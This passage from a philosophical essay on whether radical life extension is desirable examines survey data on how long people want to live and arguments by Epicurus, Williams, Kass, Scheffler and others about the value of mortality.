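This comparison exaggerates the effect of guaranteeing health, because the other two conditions, a young mind in a body that keeps ageing until 120 and a failing mind in a young body, are worse than what most people would otherwise imagine. Donner and colleagues then asked another 1,500 people a simpler question through Google Surveys. With health guaranteed, 74.4 per cent wanted to live to 120 or longer, compared with 57.4 per cent without the guarantee. The guarantee therefore reduced the share who did not choose 120 or longer from 42.6 to 25.6 per cent, a drop of about two fifths.

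Whether the right proportion is two fifths or seven tenths, those people objected to decline, not to long life. This could still be sour grapes, since the fox in the fable would also want the grapes if someone guaranteed that they were sweet. But the fox had no evidence that the grapes were sour, whereas people have plenty of evidence that very old age is often frail. If they made an error, it was to assume that a treatment that slows ageing would add years to the end of life without delaying frailty.

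More recent surveys also find that people care more about health than length of life. McKeever (2026), in *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, reports a poll of 1,000 adults for National Geographic. Sixty-four per cent would choose a shorter life without physical and mental decline over a longer life with frailty. Respondents could not choose a life that was both long and healthy, so this result does not show that they want only a modest lifespan, as is sometimes assumed. In the same poll, 61 per cent said they would pause their biological age at a particular year if they could.

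For *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?* (2018), Hornsey, Bain and colleagues surveyed 2,392 people in one study and 6,239 in another. They asked about something closer to a perfect old age, but people gave more modest answers. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life*, people wanted on average to live to 90, and the median rose only to 120 when they imagined a pill that guaranteed eternal youth.

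That is compatible with Donner and colleagues' finding that 42 per cent of respondents wanted to live indefinitely. Of all their respondents, about 20 per cent chose 85 even with lasting youth, and another 37 per cent chose 120 or 150, so the median answer was also either 120 or 150.

The bat argument is most relevant to the 20 per cent who would stop at 85 in perfect health, since decline cannot be their reason. The 37 per cent, like Dumbledore, would accept more years but not an endless life. They accept mortality but want much more life than they will get, which we would hardly expect if they had learned to love their fate, as Yudkowsky claims people do.

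### Getting used to four hundred years

If Harry is right that people used to living four hundred years would find a death at two hundred tragically early, the age people want to reach should depend on the lifespans they are used to.

The answers do cluster near the lives people already have. In a September 2025 survey of 8,750 adults, Pew Research Center asked, "If you had a choice, until what age would you want to live?" (*On average, Americans want to live until they're 91*, 2025). The average answer was 91 and the median was 90, as it had been in 2009 and 2013. Even the 120 years that people chose with a hypothetical pill for eternal youth is close to the longest human life on record. People were just as restrained about intelligence. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that the median ideal IQ in Hornsey and colleagues' research was about 130, compared with an average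 of 100. People seem to start from what is normal and add a bit.

The steady median doesn't test Harry's claim, though, because American life expectancy was 78.7 years in the 2013 report and 78 in the 2025 one. The median is also less steady than it looks. In the age bands that Pew Research Center (2025) used for comparison, the share of people wanting to reach between 91 and 100 rose from 20 to 27 per cent between 2013 and 2025, and the share content with 80 or less fell from 30 to 25 per cent. The average fell from 103 to 91, but probably only because the 2025 form accepted no number above 200. In 2013 a few people who wanted to live for centuries could raise the average considerably.

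Differences within the United States count against Harry's claim, at least in its simplest form.

| Group | Life expectancy at birth (2023) | Average age people want to reach (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Black Americans | 74 | 95 |
| White Americans | 78 | 91 |
| Hispanic Americans | 81 | 89 |
| Asian Americans | 85 | 85 |
| Men | 76 | 93 |
| Women | 81 | 88 |

The groups with the shortest life expectancy want to live the longest. This also fits poorly with premise 1, which implies that the people with the least hope of reaching 95 should be the most likely to decide that 95 is too old. Harry could reply that all these people live in one country and have the same idea of a normal lifespan. Black Americans can also see that other people live longer, which may keep them from being content with a shorter life.

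Comparing countries is of limited help. Hornsey and colleagues found that people in "holistic" cultures, which emphasise contradiction, change and context, wanted shorter lives than people in other cultures did. Psychologists often describe East Asian cultures as holistic, and life expectancy in Japan is among the highest in the world. People in holistic cultures did not differ from others in their ideals for society, so someone can want a shorter life for herself without believing, as Kass does, that shorter lives are better for everybody.

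People's expectations of how long they will live are also a poor guide to life expectancy in their country. In the Oxford Longevity Project's *The global Longevity Survey 2024* (2024), which covers 25 countries, Japanese respondents expected to live to 81.1, although life expectancy in Japan is 84.5. Ipsos' *Old age begins at 66* (2025) found that Hungarians thought old age began at 65 and expected to die at 64. In a Malay Mail (2025) report on the same research, Ipsos remarked that longer life expectancy in developed countries had not produced positive feelings about ageing.

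Comparing families might be a better test, since people whose parents died at 60 live in the same society as people whose parents reached 95. If the first group wanted shorter lives, that would support Harry, although they might also expect their own health to resemble their parents'. Pew's published results don't include this comparison.

All these tests are limited because the age that the oldest people reach has changed much less than the average lifespan. Averages differ between countries and centuries mainly because different numbers of people die young. The ninetieth Psalm, written when most people died far younger, gives a human life seventy years, or eighty for the strong. If people judge by the oldest neighbours they know, everyone who has ever answered the question had nearly the same standard. Harry's claim is plausible, given how closely people's wishes follow that standard, but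 testing it would require a society in which some people were already two hundred.

### Reasons for stopping

Before its main survey, Pew conducted more than 500 pilot interviews in which people said in their own words what they thought of much longer lives. It turned some of their concerns into statements for the survey. Most of these statements are predictions, and whether they are right doesn't depend on why people thought of them.

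Decline is the most common worry about old age and the best founded. Among Americans under 65 who think about their later years, 67 per cent feel worried, according to CNY55's *New survey shows what people fear most about aging*. Their main concerns are poor health, lack of money and becoming a burden to their families. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans Are Thinking About Aging* (2025), only 47 per cent of respondents think people have at least a fair amount of control over how sharp their minds stay. A person with these worries expects a bad old age and has not invented a benefit of death, so a guarantee of health would answer most of her objection to a longer life.

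The claim that people would outlive their friends and family is also a prediction, and whether it comes true depends on who else gets the treatment. Pew's question described a world in which the average person lived to 120, so a respondent's friends would probably still be alive. Dumbledore's fear of outliving them all would apply mainly to someone whose friends and family didn't get the treatment.

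Two thirds of Pew's respondents thought that only the wealthy would have access to the treatments, and 79 per cent thought everyone who wanted them should be able to get them. People who object to unequal access probably think longer life is good, since people seldom demand a fair share of something worthless. Two thirds also expected longer lives to strain natural resources. That would harm other people, and it could justify opposing the treatments even if everyone who took them was better off.

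The appeal to nature looks more like rationalisation. Fifty-eight per cent agreed that the treatments would be "fundamentally unnatural", but only 32 per cent chose Pew's statement that medical advances that prolong life are bad because they interfere with life's natural cycle. At least a quarter of adults therefore called the treatments unnatural without accepting the general principle. Some of them may have meant it only as a description. Simpson's reply to Meigs about the train still applies to anyone who meant it as an objection.

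Belief in an afterlife made little difference to whether people wanted the treatments. Of those who believed in life after death, 39 per cent wanted them, as did 37 per cent of those who did not. This gives little support to the idea, from terror management theory, that people handle the fear of death by believing they will survive it. If that belief reconciled people to death, believers should have been less interested in the treatments. Churchgoing did make a difference in some groups. Among white evangelical Protestants, 22 per cent of weekly churchgoers wanted the treatments, compared with 40 per cent of those who went less often. Perhaps what people hear in church affects them more than belief in an afterlife does.

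Pew did not test a statement about boredom, which philosophers discuss at length. The closest thing to a check is a 2006 comparison of countries by Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who researches human enhancement. He found no link between longer life and ennui. Commenting under *How to Seem (and Be) Deep*, Sandberg complained that even bioethicists who say death gives life meaning rarely defend the claim. If it were true, he thought, people in countries with short lifespans might find more meaning in life.

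This is very weak evidence. Suppose that in one country a fifth of babies die at birth and everyone else lives to 75, while in another everyone lives to 75. Life expectancy is

0.8 × 75 = 60 years

in the first and 75 in the second, but adults in both have exactly as long to get bored. Countries with longer lives are also richer, and money buys entertainment. National averages could hide a bored minority as well. And no country has an average lifespan above ninety, so the comparison cannot tell us about boredom at three hundred.

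By contrast, the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener reported in 2014 that people in poor countries, where lives are generally shorter, were more likely than people in rich ones to say their lives had meaning. They attributed much of the difference to religion, so their result is no better evidence that early death makes life meaningful than Sandberg's is that it doesn't.

### Wishes that cost nothing

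How many people say they want to live for ever depends heavily on how they are asked. Donner and colleagues cite a survey, described in the New York Times in 2012, in which the journalist David Ewing Duncan asked people to choose from lifespans starting at 80 years. *The American Public Increasingly Desires Life Extension*, an article on a website that campaigns for longer life, describes a YouGov poll that asked people whether they agreed with a short statement.

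| Survey | What people chose or agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Duncan | An unlimited lifespan | under 1% |
| YouGov | "I want to live forever" | about 20% |
| Oxford Longevity Project, 25 countries | A wish to live for ever | 37% |
| Donner and colleagues | An indefinite life, with mind and body both young | 42% |

The samples and the questions both differ, so wording alone may not explain the whole range. But settled opinions would not vary this much, and most people have had little chance to form one. In 2013, 54 per cent of Pew's respondents had heard nothing about treatments that might greatly extend life. Of these, 32 per cent wanted the treatments, compared with 45 per cent of those who had heard at least a little.

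The National Geographic poll found similar inconsistencies. Although 61 per cent of respondents would pause their own ageing, only 9 per cent saw ageing as a medical condition that science should actively try to treat. People were also less enthusiastic when a longer life required a sacrifice. When asked what they would give up for a safe treatment that added ten healthy years, a third said they would give up alcohol, 16 per cent would delay retirement and 15 per cent would give up their favourite food. Nearly a fifth would give up nothing. Respondents who would not give up their favourite food probably did not take the offer seriously, since few people would value a food more than ten healthy years.

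People's wishes also seem to change as the age in question gets closer. In 2013, 19 per cent of younger adults wanted to live to 78 or less, but only 6 per cent of people aged 65 and over did. Death at 78 is half a century away for a woman of 25 but only two years away for a woman of 76. The two groups were born in different decades, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, but some of the young people who chose 78 or less will probably come to regret it.

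However, older people were less keen on the treatments. 31 per cent of those over 65 wanted them, compared with 43 per cent of those between 30 and 49. This may be because slowing ageing would prolong old age for someone who is 70, but youth for someone who is 35.

Asking people to name a final age may lead them to give modest answers. In the Harry Potter chapter, Harry argues that he wants to live one more day and will want the same tomorrow, so he wants to live for ever. The last step fails if he ever stops wanting another day. But someone taking a treatment against ageing would face Harry's question of whether to go on for now more often than Pew's question of what age to live to. A man who told Pew he wanted to live to 90 could reach that age in good health and decide to carry on.

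## Would an immortal refuse to die, and would that settle the matter?

The bat argument relies on what an immortal would choose, and a man who keeps choosing another healthy year is still mortal. Yudkowsky predicted that an immortal would turn death down even after hearing its supposed benefits. That refusal would count against death, in the way that refusing to be hit counts against the bat, only if death harms people in a similar way. Some philosophers deny that death harms anyone.

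### A harm that nobody feels

Nobody survives her own death to judge it, as someone hit with a bat can judge the blow. The Greek philosopher Epicurus concluded that death is nothing to us. In a passage that Rebello (2019) quotes in *Living in the Shadow of Death*, he wrote that death is not with us while we exist, and that once it comes we no longer exist. In *Replies to critics*, Fischer (2010) endorses a summary of the argument, which begins with the observation that dead people have no sensations, and so no bad ones.

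If Epicurus was right, the comparison with the bat fails. But he gives Kass little help, because he was trying to cure people of their fear of death and never claimed that death was good for them. He certainly wanted to console people, as Yudkowsky suspects of everyone who speaks well of death, but that is no reason to skip his argument.

Most philosophers who write about death reject it. Their usual answer is the deprivation account, which the American philosopher Thomas Nagel defended in a 1970 essay. On this account, death is bad for a person, even if it doesn't hurt, because it deprives her of the good life she would otherwise have had. Nagel imagined an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. Something terrible has happened to this man, although he doesn't mind.

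Epicurus's Roman follower Lucretius pointed out that nobody regrets the ages before they were born, and asked why the ages after death should be any different. Nagel answered that a man who dies at 50 could have lived to 80, but he could not have been born much earlier, because anyone born then would have been somebody else. Rebello replies to Epicurus more practically that if nobody is ever worse off for dying, nobody has a self-interested reason to prolong her life, or to shorten it when she is in hopeless pain. Few people could believe that while deciding whether to have an operation.

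On the deprivation account, death is a harm, but its severity varies far more than that of a blow to the head. A woman who dies at 50 loses a great deal if she would have had thirty more good years, but nothing worth having if she would have had only another month of agony. An immortal offered death at 500 should therefore ask what the later years would be like.

Kass could accept all of this, since he defends mortality and not any particular person's death. In *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, an essay in the magazine First Things, he says he wishes that no one else he loves would die. Someone can consistently think that nearly every death is a loss to the person who dies and that a world without mortality would be worse. An immortal's refusal to die on a particular day therefore doesn't contradict Kass's view.

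### The woman who stopped taking the elixir

Philosophers already discuss a fictional immortal who chooses to die. In a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, a court physician tests an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos, and she lives for three centuries without ageing. By then she is cold and bored, and she refuses another dose and dies. The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued in a 1973 essay that any human who lived long enough would end up like her. He wrote that she was 342 and had been 42 for 300 years. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, report that she is 337 in the play, and that Williams was 42 when he gave the essay as a lecture.

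Williams explained EM's boredom by distinguishing two kinds of desire. A conditional desire is one a person has on the assumption that she will go on living. A woman who would rather be dead may still want her toothache treated if she has to be alive tomorrow. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a book or see a daughter grow up, gives her a reason to go on living. Williams thought that EM had no categorical desires left, because everything that could make sense to a woman of her character had already happened to her. She might acquire new ones if her character changed enough, but he doubted that she would then be the same person.

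Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin find it implausible that three hundred years would use up anyone's reasons to live. Some pleasures are self-exhausting, meaning that people who have had them once don't want them again. Others, such as food, music, sex and prayer, are repeatable if spaced out. They quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who still loved drinking water after sixty-two years. They also suspect that people who agree with Williams imagine life's projects as a library with a fixed number of books, which an immortal would eventually finish. But the number of projects isn't fixed, because new diseases keep appearing and people keep writing novels.

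The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks novelty of this kind would stop helping. After millions of great paintings, an immortal could still find one she had not seen, but it would no longer engage her. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that people don't look at paintings only to collect insights. It would be bizarre for someone to say that, after having many friends, she had got everything there was to get out of friendship.

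This is a good reply to the claim that boredom is inevitable. It does less to show that boredom is unlikely, since we can't infer much about six thousand years of drinking water from sixty-two. Gorman, who defends a weaker version of Williams's argument, allows that some people with unusual minds might enjoy living for ever, but thinks nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

Williams's worry that an immortal would become somebody else is easier to answer. *Is Immortality Desirable?* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2020) replies, much as Bostrom and Ord did, that toddlers have good reasons to grow up however much their desires will change. A critic could object that over centuries the changes would add up until nothing of the toddler was left. Even then, the person would have had a reason at each stage to continue to the next.

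EM is an immortal who chooses death, but she is only weak evidence against premise 2 of the bat argument because she is a character in a play. Čapek had no more experience of living for three hundred years than Yudkowsky has, and each writer gave his immortal the answer he found believable. EM wants to die because her life has gone bad, much as a mortal in great pain might, whereas the man at Yudkowsky's lunch proposed accepting death for the sake of some benefit. Nothing in Williams's essay suggests that she would have given up the elixir to make her life more meaningful if she had still been enjoying it.

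The American philosopher Scheffler sympathises with Williams. But according to an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he thinks Williams's examples are not really about immortality, since a mortal person can also run out of reasons to live at 60.

### Whether the immortal can leave

EM could end her life by not taking the elixir, and this matters more than her age. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin distinguish medical immortality, which protects people from disease and ageing, from true immortality, which protects them from everything. A medical immortal can still die by falling down a well. They cite longevity researcher Steven Austad's calculation that people who never aged or fell ill would live 5,775 years on average. If the risk were constant, such a person would have about a 1 in 5,775 chance of dying each year, an 84 per cent chance of reaching 1,000 and an 18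 per cent chance of reaching 10,000.

Yudkowsky's question only makes sense for an immortal who is able to die, such as a medical immortal. Campaigners for longer life generally mean medical immortality too. True immortality is mostly a religious idea, and in religion heaven and hell may both be inescapable.

Some of the most frightening objections apply only to a life that nobody can end. Rebello describes two: an immortal would lose the freedom to end her own life, and she might be stuck in a miserable existence for ever. Neither is a reason to refuse a very long life that she could choose to end. Williams's argument is also weaker against such a life, because a person who gets bored after 300 years and then chooses to die has still had 220 years more than someone who dies at 80. Gorman's bet looks much better if people can choose to die.

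Being able to choose death has drawbacks too, though. An immortal would have to be bored for a while before she knew that the boredom was permanent. Hauskeller (2021), in *When Death Comes Too Late*, discusses Williams's view that reaching such indifference is so bad that people would do better to die first. Rebello adds that choosing to die could be more agonising for someone who might otherwise live for millennia, because she would be giving up more. People who dread such a choice may prefer not to have it. But mortals face the opposite risk of dying while they still have plenty to live for, as a great many people already do.

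Kass objects that conquering death is not something "we can try for a while" before deciding whether we like the results. A commenter under *How to Seem (and Be) Deep* proposed doing just that, because nobody knows what a person would feel like after 300 years. The commenter is right that an individual could try it, provided they could still choose to die. But Kass may be right about a whole society, because people used to living for centuries would be unlikely to agree to give it up if the experiment went badly.

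### Getting the benefits without dying

Kass claims that mortality has four benefits. For each one, we can ask whether people could have it without dying, as Yudkowsky asked about the woman who had learned to say kind things promptly.

The first benefit is interest. Kass doubts that a professional tennis player would enjoy playing 25 per cent more games, or that Don Juan would be happier with 1,250 conquests than with 1,000. Perhaps he is right, but the tennis player could take up something else. If he tired of everything, he would have the problem Williams describes, and he could choose to die, as EM did.

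Kass's second benefit of mortality is seriousness, because people who know their time is limited get on with things. The philosopher Todd May, whom Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote at length, makes the same point about choices. He became a philosopher and had to give up being a novelist, whereas an immortal could be one and then the other. He thinks this would spare immortals a painful kind of regret, but that their friendships would become less serious because "there would always be time" for another friendship.

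Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that a medical immortal doesn't have unlimited time, since she could die in any year and knows it. They add that we live far longer than people did 150 years ago and have not become listless. But life expectancy has only doubled in that time. Someone who expects to live 5,775 years has about seventy times as long as we do, and she might well put off writing her novel for a century.

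But deadlines also come from sources other than death. A daughter is four for only a year, however long her father lives, and a mathematician has to hurry if a rival is about to publish a proof. When the commenter bw praised the single opportunity that never returns, someone answered that the same opportunity never comes again in a life of any length. bw feared that even this depended on death, but the father's case suggests that it doesn't. Some of the urgency that Kass values would survive in an endless life, and mortality doesn't reliably produce it anyway. Bioethics Today quotes the bioethicist Daniel Callahan, who said at 75 that knowing he would die had not made him think more seriously about life. Kass concedes that a strong desire to understand things needs no deadline, and that the best friendships may be able to grow indefinitely.

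Beauty and love are third on Kass's list. He asks whether flowers would be as beautiful if they didn't wither, and how deeply one immortal could love another. Flowers would still wither in a world of immortals, so people could still enjoy what is fleeting. Love is harder to assess. Some of its tenderness surely comes from knowing that the other person will die. But parents don't wish their children were frail so that they could love them more, and most people would think something was wrong with a parent who did.

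The last benefit is nobility. Kass argues that only someone with a life to lose can give it for others, so immortals cannot be noble. Nobility depends on mortality more than the other benefits do, but only true immortals would be unable to make this sacrifice. A medical immortal could still die, and would risk thousands of years of life by running into a burning house. It is also odd to count this courage in favour of mortality. Fires let firefighters show bravery and beatings with bats let people show fortitude, but that is no reason to want more of either.

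Kass also tells the story of Odysseus, who turned down the goddess Calypso's offer to make him immortal. This is the reverse of Yudkowsky's thought experiment, because the person choosing is mortal. However, Calypso's offer required Odysseus to stay on her island, and he wanted to go home to his wife, so we don't know whether he would have accepted immortality for himself and Penelope in Ithaca.

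### Scheffler and the immortal's judgement

Scheffler's argument is more fundamental than Kass's list, because he thinks mortality is part of what makes it possible for us to value things at all. The philosopher John Danaher reconstructs the argument in another piece for IEET. People measure achievement by stages of life, so learning to read is an accomplishment for a child and not for an adult. They understand health, safety, loss and danger in relation to a life that can end. They also make decisions assuming that time is scarce, so that choosing one thing means giving up another. If nobody could die, Scheffler argues, much of this would disappear, and it is not clear that what remained would be a human life.

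In *Fear, Death, and Confidence* he holds that it is reasonable to fear death, so he doesn't conclude that people should be cheerful about dying. But he also holds that we need to die if we are to remain confident that what we do is worth doing. This position is awkward but not contradictory, and it doesn't look like sour grapes, because he still grants that there is reason to fear death.

If Scheffler is right, the immortal may be a poor judge of mortality. Suppose someone tells a man who cannot be injured that mortality would let him feel the relief of getting good news from a doctor. He has never been in danger, so he has little idea what he is turning down. His ignorance makes his refusal weaker evidence against mortality, but it doesn't make the refusal evidence for mortality. Mortals, including Scheffler, are just as ignorant of what immortals would come to value, because no one has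 lived an immortal life.

Danaher stresses that the argument concerns a life that must go on for ever. Someone who can still die in an accident understands danger, and she has to choose between careers if the jobs she wants are open only now. Danaher accepts that a very long life would still change some familiar values, and he describes it as a kind of bet in which people risk exchanging values they know for others they don't. He is less persuaded by the point about stages, since people with enough ingenuity could divide a life of any length into stages. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suggest that even truly immortal people might go on caring about things, whether or not this amounted to valuing them in Scheffler's sense.

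### When everyone refuses and everyone loses

Many defences of mortality are about what death does for other people, rather than for the immortal himself. Lucretius held that nobody owns life outright and that each generation has it on a lease. Kass says that the old must "wither and give ground" if their children are to flower. He also says that slower ageing might be a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains from the treatment but all are worse off if everyone takes it.

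An example with invented numbers shows why refusals can't settle such a case. Suppose 100 people could live indefinitely. Each would lose 10 units of wellbeing by accepting a finite life, and would give 0.2 units to each of the 99 others by making room for them.

| What the other 99 people do | Result for someone who refuses | Result for someone who accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None of them accept | 0 | −10 |
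| 50 of them accept | 10 | 0 |
| All of them accept | 19.8 | 9.8 |

Each person is better off by 10 if she refuses, whatever the others do. So all 100 immortals would refuse if asked Yudkowsky's question one at a time. But if everyone refuses, nobody gains anything, whereas if everyone accepts, each person loses 10 and receives 0.2 from each of the other 99, a total of 19.8, which leaves her 9.8 better off. Taxes work the same way. Most people would decline to pay if the choice were theirs alone, but that doesn't mean they would be better off in a country without taxes.

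To deal with this, Yudkowsky would have to ask the immortals whether they would all accept mortality together. In the example they should say yes. But if each person gave each of the others only 0.1, everyone would receive 9.9 and lose 10, and they should say no. So the answer depends on how large the benefits are, which nobody can work out from the bat analogy.

Mortality also has to be compared with other ways of getting the same benefits. Suppose that limits on how long anyone could hold a powerful job would give each person three quarters of the same benefit, or 0.15 from each of the 99 others, at a loss of 1. Each person would then gain 99 × 0.15 − 1 = 13.85, which is more than mortality offers. Adding mortality to these limits would give each person at most another 4.95, at a loss of 10. The philosopher John K. Davis presses opponents of life extension to make this kind of comparison,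 asking how bad the social consequences would be and whether something less drastic than withholding the treatment could prevent them. For crowding, he suggests letting people have the treatment on condition that they limit how many children they have.

Rebello reports that Martha Nussbaum objects to such limits because a world with few births would lack the goods of raising children, and because immortals who had enjoyed the care of older generations would be parasites on a system they were ending. Rebello replies that the problem depends on how many people choose to live indefinitely. If immortality were open to everyone and only a few took it, most families would carry on as before. That is true, but it is an awkward defence of immortality because it works only while most people turn it down. Rebello also describes David Benatar's proposal for an elixir that makes people sterile, so each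 person would have to choose between endless life and children. An antidote could let them change their minds.

In *Not Very Anti-Death* (2012), a blog post, Jeff Kaufman points out that if the Earth can support only so many people, ending death means that the same number are alive at any time, but they live longer and have far fewer children. With a steady population of 8 billion and lives of 80 years, there are 8 billion / 80 = 100 million births a year. If people lived 5,775 years on average, there would be about 1.4 million. Children under 18 would fall from over a fifth of the population to about 0.3 per cent.

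Kaufman isn't sure whether that would be better or worse. People would keep their friends and have time to master difficult subjects, but they might also have trouble moving on from what they learned first. Richard Ngo, in a 2022 post called *My attitude towards death*, notes that a utilitarian could go further and argue that if the population is fixed and each extra year adds less to a life than the one before, total welfare is higher when new people replace the old. Ngo doesn't expect humanity to reach such a limit for a very long time, so he treats the point as fairly abstract. Yudkowsky's question also leaves out the people who would be born in place of the immortals, since nobody can ask them.

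In 2019 the economist Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues reported that after eminent life scientists died early, researchers who had never worked with them published about 8 per cent more in the dead scientists' fields. This is a real but modest benefit of turnover, and compulsory retirement might produce much of it without anyone dying.

Dictators are a harder case. Spain became a democracy after Francisco Franco died in 1975, and term limits could not have removed him because he controlled the law. A Franco who never aged might have ruled for centuries. He could still have lost power in a coup or a war, and the treatment that kept him alive would have kept his opponents alive too. But the worry is about the rare ruler who survives all of that, and we can learn little about him from the records of ordinary dictators. His refusal to die would not help us judge whether his death would be good.

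### The dragon and the consolations

Bostrom's fable of the dragon is a parallel argument for removing death. The dragon, which stands for ageing, demands ten thousand people every evening, and more as the population grows. When engineers propose a missile that might kill it, the king's adviser on morality objects that the finitude of life is a blessing for every individual, whether he knows it or not. Bostrom took that line almost word for word from Kass. The missile takes years to develop but kills the dragon, and the king is stricken to realise that they could have saved millions of people by starting much sooner.

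The fable has the same weakness as the bat argument. Readers know from the first page that the dragon is a monster, and it provides nothing that anyone could want. Someone who believes that mortality deepens love or makes room for children will think the dragon represents it poorly. But Bostrom adds a point about timing that the bat argument lacks. He grants that stories about accepting death made sense when nobody could do anything about it. He objects that people keep telling them once they can do something, and that the stories then delay the work.

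Consolation might not survive that change anyway. *Extreme prolongevity or the dilemma of vampires* (2009), another essay in First Things, argues that people can hardly regard death as acceptable once it is no longer inevitable. Kass has a similar worry about health. He quotes Montaigne, who found that he clung to life less when he was ill, and concludes that people who stayed vigorous to the end would find death more shocking. They probably would, but that is a strange reason to keep people frail, since frailty makes the end of life easier by making the years before it worse.

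Ngo thinks much of the hostility to longevity research is a defence against fear, which people have suppressed because they could do nothing with it, though he is wary of assuming that other people are like him. He separates fearing death from loving life, and says his own wish to avoid death in the long run comes mostly from fear, as Dumbledore suspected Harry's did.

People who argue about whether death is good are often answering three different questions. One is whether death is bad for the person who dies. If the deprivation account is right, it is bad for her whenever she would otherwise have had more good life. An immortal's refusal to die is some evidence on this question, because he is judging his own future.

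The immortal's choice has no bearing on whether people are reasonable to console themselves while death is unavoidable, since he has nothing to be consoled for. A woman with an incurable cancer who decides that eighty years were enough harms nobody, and she may have a better final year for it. She doesn't need to believe anything false, since she can think that more years would have been good and still choose not to spend her remaining time resenting their loss. But if a health minister cut research into ageing because he considered death a blessing, his consoling belief would harm other people.

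Whether people should end death, if they ever can, depends on how doing so would affect everyone, including children who might not be born if people stopped dying. Someone can think that death is bad for those who die and still doubt that ending it should be a priority. Kaufman, for example, thinks a death is bad partly because the dead person misses out on future joy, but concludes that defeating death matters only to the extent that a year of a longer life is better than a year of a shorter one.
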